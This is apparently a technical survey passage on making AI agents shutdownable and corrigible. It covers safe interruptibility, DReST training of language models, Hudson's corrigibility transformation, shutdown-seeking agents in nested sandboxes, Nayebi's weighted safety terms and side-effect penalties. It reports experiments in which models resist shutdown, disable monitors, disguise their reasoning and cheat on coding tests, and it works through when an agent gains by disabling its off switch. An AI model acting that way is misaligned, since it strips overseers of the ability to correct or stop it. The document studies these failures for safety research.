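- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the act a′ that actually follows.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a supervised room and earn 10, or take a detour and earn 8. On half its visits to the room, a supervisor takes over and makes it stop, which earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values entering the room at 10, because the best action there is still to go on and deliver. Sarsa values it at 5, because it averages over what happens, including the forced stops. A robot trained with Sarsa therefore learns to take the detour and avoid its supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa corrects this by using, in its updates, the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor forced.

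*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues that fits this analysis. In a small grid, an agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown. An agent trained with A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from the results of its own behaviour, learned to resist. Thornley and colleagues object that safe interruptibility doesn't work for algorithms like A2C. They also point out that it only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise badly and resist after deployment.

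The convergence result holds in the limit. Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so people must leave it enough uninterrupted attempts. In a single run without resets, the agent can do this only if it can reach every state from every other, which an irreversible action prevents.

If a supervisor always steps in before the agent deletes the archive, the agent never observes the consequences, and its estimate for deletion stays at its initial value. If that value was high, the agent will delete the archive as soon as nobody is there to stop it. If the supervisor lets one deletion through, the agent gets a single observation, which has a 60% chance of being +10, and can never get another. Resetting the world between attempts would solve this problem, but that is only possible in a simulator.

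Permanent shutdown causes a separate problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. If the supervised room contains a switch that turns the robot off for good on half its visits, the chance of shutdown becomes a fact about the room. The robot can do nothing valuable once it is off, so Q-learning also values the room at 5, and the robot takes the detour. The result therefore covers only temporary overrides of an agent's acts, in a world where the agent can recover from anything. It does not keep the agent from irreversible acts, and the exploration it relies on would eventually include all of them.

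### Preferences between trajectories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

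Lacking a preference between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a POST agent can collect 3 coins in a short run, or 5 or 6 coins in a long one. It prefers 6 coins to 5, but has no preference between either of these and the 3 coins. An indifferent agent would value all three equally, so it could not prefer 6 to 5. No utility function can represent the POST agent's preferences. A theorem by Thornley about when agents try to cause or prevent shutdown assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to this proposal.

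After deployment, an agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it has to choose between gambles over lengths. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. More precisely, neutrality applies when two gambles give some probability to the same set of lengths. If one gamble is at least as good as the other for each of those lengths, and better for at least one, the agent reliably chooses it, whatever the probabilities are. Thornley also derives a stronger version, in which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths.

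The step from POST to neutrality assumes, roughly, that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violated this to someone who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it. The step from neutrality to accepting shutdown further assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length and better for some length. This is plausible when resistance uses up time or resources that the agent could spend on its task. But it fails if the agent can disable the switch without using time or resources, or if disabling it also helps with the task.

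A special reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), trains agents to satisfy POST. The agent repeats the same task many times in runs that it can't tell apart. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the second run pays about 95% of the normal reward if the agent repeats its first length and 105% if it switches. Because the agent doesn't know which run it is in, it can't alternate on purpose. The best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this when there is more than one run.

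### Experiments with DReST

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in small grids containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which is 1 when it chooses each of two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. In their main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed the button to add four more. Ten agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed it and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Ten DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Both kinds of agent took about the same time to train.

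Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended this to neural networks and unfamiliar tasks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). On grids not used in training, DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the learning algorithm, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 against the ordinary agents' 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

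They then fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down and how well to do a task. In one choice, a model could deliver an analysis scoring 3 or 5 and shut down after 50,000 timesteps, or deliver one scoring 7 or 9 and shut down after 100,000. The models learned to avoid the lower-scoring analysis at each length and to vary which length they chose. On new kinds of task, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning.

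The harder test was whether this training would make models neutral when the length was uncertain. In one test question, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It could write a script that reduced the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the time spent would lower the two scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it. A neutral agent refuses because the script lowers the score at both lengths. The figures below show the percentage of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown, both in the main test and in a second test where the gain in expected score was small.

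| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate every time. In the second test, the rate twice fell below 50%, which suggests that DReST did more than add noise, since random answers would only bring the rate towards 50%. The DReST models still influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the score for some length and lowered it for none. But in the main test, all four models still gave up score to influence shutdown in about two thirds of their answers or more.

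An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported much stronger results with two smaller models. For one of them, the share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1%. In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options partly explained these results. The figures in the table come from the paper's current version, which reports new experiments with randomised order. They are good evidence that DReST can teach a model to vary its choice of length, but the evidence that this produces neutrality is weaker.

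### Objections to neutrality

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, objects that an agent of Thornley's kind treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose a command works 99.9% of the time, and the agent has a minute left. It can write a handover note, worth 5 to it whatever happens, or gather resources for its own plans, worth 4 if the command works and 50 if it fails. With the true probabilities, gathering resources is worth about 4.05, so the note is better. But an agent that gives both outcomes equal weight values gathering resources at 27. It remains neutral because it doesn't try to make the command fail, but it spends its last minute preparing for a future that will almost certainly not happen.

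Subagents raise a similar problem. A reply to a reader's question under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating subagents if they help at every possible trajectory length. The reply offers two defences. First, an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, while building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process. Second, a neutral agent won't give anything up to delay shutdown by hiding what it is doing, so people will probably notice and be able to intervene. The second point also partly answers Hudson's objection, but it helps only if people can react before the agent does something irreversible.

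Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality reduces performance too much. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases they would be better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely. In one of Thorstad's grids, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, which is enough time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how much it can lose.

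Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know about this gap, since their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. The size of the loss depends on who controls the length of a run. An agent has no extension to forgo if operators decide when it stops, but Thorstad's objection is much stronger if the agent has to do something to keep running. A model that refuses to write the script passes the safety test but gives up 0.4 points of expected score.

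POST discourages irreversible acts whose only benefit to the agent is a longer run, such as spending an hour destroying the off switch, but it does not discourage other irreversible acts. If a flawed goal gives +10 for deleting the archive, deletion is better at every trajectory length, so a neutral agent deletes it. Thornley and colleagues present neutrality as a second line of defence, meant to let people stop an agent that has already learned the wrong preferences between trajectories of the same length. Stopping the agent does not undo the irreversible acts it took earlier.

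### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's alternative takes almost any goal and changes the reward so that the agent accepts shutdown and other updates. In one of Hudson's examples, a robot has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can go directly to its target, or first detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The numbers here are invented. Going directly is worth 10 if the robot refuses any request and 5 if it accepts, because it is then shut down half the time. The detour wastes time, so it is worth 8 either way.

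1. The designer gives the robot a free option to refuse requests. Once refusing costs nothing, the detour is pointless, and the best plan is to go directly and refuse.
2. The robot receives a reward for each act as soon as it chooses it, equal to the act's predicted long-run value under the original goal. Its discount factor is 0, so it has no reason to protect its future rewards.
3. The reward for accepting a request is set to the value the same act would have had if the robot had refused. Going directly now earns 10 either way, and the detour earns 8.
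4. The robot receives a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Going directly and accepting earns 10.1, which is the highest reward available.

The agent can still carry out long plans with a zero discount factor, because each immediate reward already contains a prediction of the whole future. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first request for an update, the agent does as well as it would have under the original goal. The proof assumes that an act has the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent has. The new goal also gives the agent no reason to prevent people from interrupting an act partway through. When updates leave the original goal in place, no other corrigible goal performs better by the original goal's standard.

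To cover successor agents, Hudson adds a penalty, large enough to outweigh every possible benefit, for creating any agent that isn't corrigible. This goes further than utility indifference, but the designer must be able to list the acts that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those acts to later work.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. Without the transformed goal, models that could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. With it, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated 92% of the time, compared with 87% without the transformed goal. Continued cheating is expected, because the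 transformation is meant to change how an agent responds to correction and leave its original goal alone.

For the same reason, it doesn't protect the archive. The agent values each act as if it will refuse every update and pursue its original goal indefinitely. If that goal gives +10 for deletion, the agent deletes the files, giving no weight to the possibility that people will later correct the goal and want them back. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone can request an update, and suggests combining the transformation with incentives for caution.

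An agent may also prevent shutdown as a side effect of its work. The transformation removes the benefit of cutting the cable to the off switch, but if the quickest route to the target goes through the cable, the robot still has a reason to cut it. Hudson notes that the goal doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so designers need to ensure that disrupting the update channel has at least a small downside.

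### Shutdown as the goal

A more radical solution is to give an agent the goal of being shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson argue that such an agent would act as a tripwire, because if it became capable enough to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down instead of harming people. People could get useful work out of a less capable agent by offering to shut it down in return.

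Soares and colleagues' objection to high shutdown payoffs applies directly here, because the agent could threaten or harm people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks. Thornley and colleagues add that the agent might try to prevent anyone from ever turning it back on, and do serious harm in the process.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the agent the primary goal of being shut down and tries to make shutdown easier than any harmful alternative. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any worrying ability gives the agent a quick way out. For example, the designers could tell the agent about a public website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. An agent that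 gained unrestricted internet access could then shut itself down immediately. An agent that can't escape does best by pursuing its secondary goal of being helpful.

Conitzer gives an informal theorem that people who use this method will never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions:

- every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- people build and test an AI with abilities in between before they build the dangerous one;
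- that AI escapes and presses the button at once;
- people then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. The second rules out sudden jumps in ability. The fourth could easily fail if a company responded to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

The third assumption concerns irreversible acts before shutdown. An agent that could press the button now might first make major changes to the world to make its plan less likely to fail, or create other AIs to check that it stayed off. Unlike an indifferent or neutral agent, it would have a reason to do these things even if its ordinary task were harmless. Conitzer would tell it to shut down quickly and without affecting much else, but a designer then has to specify what counts as a small effect. Methods for limiting an agent's impact would help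 with this.

Shutdown itself may do lasting damage. Conitzer describes an AI that spends years failing to escape while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then finds a way to turn itself off. To make this less likely, any way out of the inner sandbox should be one that an agent finds either immediately or never.

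## Safety terms ranked above the task

An agent built to accept shutdown can still delete the archive first, because the schemes above leave its task goal unchanged. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi adds goals such as honesty and low impact, and weights them so heavily that the task can't outweigh them. Nayebi describes this as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, with guarantees that extend over many steps. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version followed in workshop proceedings in February 2026.

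### A no-go result for single rewards

Nayebi begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of one reward. It concerns POMDPs with three features:

- a shutdown act, after which the agent earns 0 forever;
- a tampering act, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but in which the reward is still positive.

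No single reward function makes an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every such environment. An agent that expects any reward from continuing won't choose to shut down. Tampering yields more reward than acting honestly, so the agent tampers. If the only route to a large reward leads through a catastrophe, the agent takes it. The shutdown argument is weaker than the other two because Soares and colleagues want an agent to shut down on request, not of its own accord.

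Nayebi's scheme also adds its terms into one number per round, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers, so having several terms doesn't exempt the scheme from the no-go result. The multi-step theorem avoids the result by assuming that rewards always stay within fixed limits, which excludes tampering that replaces them with much larger ones.

### Five weighted terms

In each round, the agent receives five utilities:

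1. Deference is +1 if the agent proposes an act and waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the agent's move leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and falls to −1 as the move changes that probability.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is minus the average change that the move makes to a set of auxiliary goals, a form of attainable utility preservation.
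5. Task utility lies between −B and B.

The second and fourth terms compare the result of the move with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent maximises the weighted sum of all five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. If c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty, the weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

In the archive example, B is 20. If c is 0.5, the weights 200, 120, 110, 100 and 1 meet all the conditions. With these weights, deleting the archive without asking lowers the agent's deference term by 400, while the task term can vary by at most 40.

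Theorem 1 states that, in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no impact, and does as well at the task as these limits allow. The proof takes a policy that sometimes breaks a rule and corrects only those moves. If the agent waits instead of acting alone, it gains 2α₁ and loses at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in impact and 2Bα₅ in the task. The first inequality ensures that the gain exceeds the total loss. The other two ensure the same when the proof corrects lies and impact.

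This is much stronger than deference from uncertainty. In the off-switch game, an agent that is 99% sure the archive is clutter had an incentive of only 0.2 to ask. Under these weights, its incentive is several hundred however often the human errs, so it would defer even to a toddler. Nayebi gives a case in which the act is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, so the human loses 2 even though the agent obeys every rule. But in a single round, the human benefits on average if they stop every act that looks worse than shutdown and if shutdown itself does no harm on average.

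The one-round result also tolerates small errors. Let ε be the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned reward. The probability of breaking a rule is then at most

ε · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the margins Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three inequalities. With the weights above, the margins are 40, 80 and 10. To keep the probability below 1%, ε has to be below about 0.07, which is demanding when the rewards run into the hundreds.

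### Finite and infinite priority

The ranking depends on the limit B. In a January 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi points out that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) avoids this problem by making obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely more valuable than the task. It uses lexicographic utilities, which compare options on the first criterion and use the second only to break ties. These utilities lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, by which enough small gains eventually add up to more than any large one.

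If safety terms have infinite priority, the task affects the agent's choice only when options tie exactly on safety. Under uncertainty such ties are rare, because almost any act slightly changes the chance of a successful shutdown, so the task would hardly ever count. Finite weights let a designer decide how small a risk must be before the agent may ignore it.

Telling a model what to put first may not be enough to make it do so. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence.

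### The condition on the discount factor

Theorem 3 extends the scheme to T rounds, in which the agent maximises the discounted sum of its weighted totals. Correcting a bad move still gains at least the relevant margin in that round, but it may also change every later round. Since each round's total lies between −B_max and B_max, where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the later rounds can lose at most

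ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ)

The theorem assumes that all three margins are larger than ε₀. (The printed proof fails to multiply the loss by the probability of the bad move here. This factor is needed because the later rounds differ only if the agent makes that move.) Under this assumption, an agent that plans perfectly and has exact learned terms never breaks a rule.

This assumption holds only when γ is small, a restriction Nayebi does not draw out. The third margin is less than α₄. B_max is more than 4α₄, because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The assumption therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), which holds only if γ is below 1/9. Including the other two margins lowers the limit to 1/11. The limit falls further if the agent can have small impacts, because its general form is c/(9 + 2c), which is 0.05 for c = 0.5 and about 0.011 for c = 0.1. With the example weights, γ has to be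 below about 0.009.

The appendix to the July 2025 version gives a limit of 1/3 for c = 1, on the grounds that a designer can enlarge the third margin by increasing α₄. This leaves out that the three weights above α₄ then have to grow as well, which raises B_max. For larger discount factors, the appendix recommends clipping rewards. Clipping doesn't help, because the limit of 1/11 already assumes a negligible task reward, and clipping the safety terms would shrink the margins too. The 2026 text keeps the assumption.

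With a discount factor of γ = 1/11, the agent counts a permanent loss of 1 unit per round as a total loss of only 1.1 units, so it has little reason of its own to avoid irreversible harm. Theorem 3 is close to Theorem 1 applied separately in each round.

### What happens with a longer horizon

The scheme can fail when γ is large, so the strict condition is not only the result of a loose proof. With the example weights and γ = 0.99, an agent that could disable its off switch in this round would lose at most 620 in safety terms by doing so instead of waiting: 400 for deference, 120 for switch access and 100 for impact. Even without counting the task, an agent that is running gets 200 in every later round by waiting for approval. Once it is off, it makes none of the moves that the deference term rewards, so that term is 0.

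If the human will switch the agent off in the next round, the agent loses 200 in each round after that, a discounted total of about 19,600. It therefore does better by disabling the switch if it thinks the chance of shutdown is above about 3%. Once the switch is disabled, the agent can keep asking for approval forever. The switch-access term doesn't penalise it again, because the switch would stay disabled even if the agent did nothing. At γ = 1/11, the discounted total is less than 2, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

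Giving deference infinite priority wouldn't solve this problem. If the agent maximized only its discounted total of deference, it would lose 2 units now by disabling the switch and save about 98 units whenever this prevented a shutdown. It would therefore disable the switch if the chance of shutdown were above about 2%.

The agent in Theorem 3 maximises the sum of the safety terms, and an agent that runs for longer has more chances to pass the deference test. This counts against the possible defence that the safety terms test single moves and that waiting passes the deference test whatever happens later.

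A better solution is to set the agent's discount factor to 0, as in *Corrigibility Transformation*, and judge the safety terms one round at a time. The designer would replace the task term with its predicted long-run value and raise the safety weights to match. If that prediction used γ = 0.99, B would rise from 20 to 2,000. Theorem 1 would then apply in every round, even to an agent with long-term plans. But the agent would do nothing now to stay able to defer later, unless the switch-access or impact terms happened to reward it.

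Learning and planning errors also matter more over many rounds. The bound on the probability of failure contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For ten rounds at γ = 1/11, this factor is about 2.6 billion. It is so large because Nayebi measures the planner's shortfall from the first round, where a mistake in the tenth round has almost no weight. If the planner were equally accurate when measured anew from each round, the factor would be ten.

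Successors obey shutdown in this theorem because Nayebi defines creating a subagent as an action that copies the five utilities into it. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that builds a successor another way, such as by writing and running ordinary code.

### Net benefit over many rounds

Theorem 3 also includes a lower bound on how much better off people are than if they had shut the agent down immediately. With no errors at all, the bound is

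(g − B) · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1))

Here g is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. Nayebi says the bound is informative when g is at least B. But no round can be worth more than B, so g can at most equal B. When g equals B, the bound is 0 and the theorem allows no error. In every other case the bound is negative, even for a perfect agent. If g is 6, B is 20 and γ is 0.05, it guarantees only that people lose no more than about 15 over ten rounds.

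The bound is this weak because the proof allows immediate shutdown to be worth as much as B in every round. One could get a stronger result by assuming that each round is at least as good for the human as shutdown at the start would have been. But a human who compares continuing only with stopping now can't ensure that this assumption holds, because earlier irreversible acts may have made stopping worse than it was at the start.

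### Waiting, doing nothing and approved acts

Waiting also does no harm in Nayebi's game, because the human answers in the same round, and any act without approval counts as a failure. If a chemical plant springs a leak and the operator takes ten minutes to answer, an agent that closes the valve at once breaks the deference rule, while one that waits meets the standard of Theorem 1 however much damage the leak does. Operators can approve emergency measures in advance, but only for emergencies they foresee.

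The impact term depends on how "doing nothing" is defined. In the July 2025 version, doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, so the agent would be penalised even for changes that happen by themselves, such as a switch whose battery runs down. The 2026 text compares the agent's move with how the world would have developed without that move. This is more realistic, but letting the leak continue now counts as no impact, while stopping it counts as a large one if any auxiliary goal depends on the outcome. The agent would then rather propose doing nothing than closing the valve.

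The same applies to acts the human wants. According to the proof in the July 2025 version, the term is meant to prevent irreversible acts that the human hasn't explicitly approved. But the agent calculates the penalty after the human's reply, so it penalises approved acts as well. If an auxiliary goal depends on the archive, the agent never proposes deleting it, even when everyone knows it is clutter. If none does, the deletion carries no penalty and only the human's judgement protects the files. The proofs don't require any particular auxiliary goals, and Nayebi's worked examples concern the off switch and the agent's own values.

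Two details weaken the protection further. The proof assumes that an agent that waits never damages the switch, but the human might approve an action that breaks the switch as a side effect. When some impacts are very small, the weights also have to be extremely far apart, so Nayebi suggests designers could ignore impacts below a threshold. An agent could then delete the archive a few files at a time, because each deletion would fall below the threshold.

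### The control meter

People may also lose control gradually, without any single act that disables a switch. Nayebi represents this with a control meter L, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when people have lost control completely. After each act a, it changes to

L′ = min(1, L + η(a) + ξ)

where η(a) is a risk score between 0 and 1 that the designer assigns to the act, and ξ is random noise that averages 0. The meter is only a device for the proof, and the agent receives no reward for keeping it low.

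A corrigible agent may not, on average, raise the meter more than doing nothing would. In the proof, doing nothing has a risk score of 0, so oversight never weakens by itself. Since no score can be negative, the agent can generally meet this condition only with acts that also score 0. The theorem then limits the chance that L ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds to exp(−λ²/2T). This limit is very weak, since for λ = 0.5 and 100 rounds it allows a 99.9% chance that people lose more than half of their control.

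### What someone can check in advance

These theorems concern agents whose designers have built in the five utilities. For an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing except run the program internally and, if the program finishes, disable its own off switch. This agent misbehaves exactly if the program halts, so a general test for misbehaviour would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi shows that adding current methods of AI oversight, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, doesn't make such a test possible.

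The result rules out a test that works for every agent. People can still prove that particular agents are safe, and they can discover misbehaviour by watching it happen.

Nayebi's alternative is to check only the next H steps. The verifier simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated probability of misbehaviour is below one quarter. Nayebi claims that this efficiently determines whether the probability is exactly zero, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. Probably no other efficient test can determine this either. An agent could pick random values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave only if they satisfied it, so the test would have to recognise formulas that no values satisfy. Complexity theorists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. Simulations can still reveal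 misbehaviour that isn't too rare, since about 3,000 of them give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

The check also needs a good simulator, because nobody can delete the real archive 3,000 times, and it covers only the next H steps. Nayebi recommends repeating it, which would catch an agent that waits until the first check is over. But a later check may come after the last chance to prevent the harm. Suppose a car is 12 seconds from a cliff and needs 5 seconds to stop. A check of the next 10 seconds finds no fall, and if the next check comes 10 seconds later, the car can no longer stop. Each check has to cover a long enough period to find the harm while people can still prevent it. If an agent deletes records that nobody will need for years, the check has to cover years.

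## Penalties for closing off options

The low-impact term in Nayebi's scheme comes from research on agents whose designers have left something out of the goal. A reward for carrying a box across a room, for example, rarely includes a penalty for breaking a vase in the way. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner, Stuart Armstrong and others have looked for a general penalty on closing off options. The aim is for an agent to avoid making what people value unattainable, even if it doesn't know what that is.

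In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue for penalising the loss of options by treating goal design as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, the next correction solves the problem. If it breaks an expensive machine, even a perfect reward function can't restore it. Because the machine was useful for making many products, breaking it sets back many goals at once. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows how to specify it.

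A penalty on lost options discourages an assistant from deleting the archive even if the files are worthless under every goal it considers. Without the penalty, an optimal assistant that defers only because it is uncertain about the goal may delete them.

### Measuring lost options

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein have the agent maximise its task utility minus a scaled penalty for impact. The task utility has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so success at the task can't pay for an arbitrarily large impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into two choices. The agent's total reward for a step is

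r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where s′ is the state that follows the act, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The measures build on reachability. R(x; y) is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. At γ = 1, it is the chance of ever arriving. There are three main measures of deviation:

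- unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state;
- relative reachability is the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), so it counts every state that has become harder to reach than it was from the baseline;
- attainable utility is the average of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)| over a set of auxiliary reward functions r, where V_r(s) is the most that an agent pursuing r could earn from s.

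Suppose a file can be on the disk, in the recycle bin or erased. The agent can move it between the disk and the bin in one step, and can erase it from the bin, but can't bring it back after that. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | Disk | Bin | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Bin | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the file on the disk as the baseline, moving it to the bin has an unreachability of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a relative reachability penalty of (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. Erasing it has an unreachability of 1 and a relative reachability penalty of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. Without discounting, moving the file to the bin has no penalty under either measure, while erasing it has an unreachability of 1 and a relative reachability penalty of 2/3.

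The unreachability penalty has a serious flaw because it reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg it would incur no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as more states become unreachable, so the agent still has a reason to limit the damage. For the same reason, it can allow tasks that require some irreversible acts, such as making an omelette, which a strict ban on those acts would rule out.

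The attainable utility penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch when the operators are about to use it. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch is a gain in ability compared with doing nothing.

### Baselines and their failures

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a conveyor-belt restaurant. After each of the agent's acts, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square further, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for losing its starting options takes the dish off the belt. This behavior is called interference. The starting state becomes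 a bad baseline only once the world has had time to change by itself, so interference can't appear in a model with a single act, where the dish is still on the belt when the model ends.

A better baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. If the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain, keeping the vase safe leads to a total penalty of 18. The agent can keep the reward and avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. Because offsetting takes two actions, a model that ended after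 the first would show only the rescue.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, and after that the baseline includes the safe vase. However, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still falling at the next step and will break even if the agent then does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase.

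Inaction rollouts address this problem. The agent simulates two futures in which it does nothing more, one starting after the act and the other after a step of doing nothing, and compares them. In the version by Krakovna and colleagues, the value of a state for each purpose becomes a discounted average over the whole rollout:

(1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

where s₀ is the state itself and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent stays idle.

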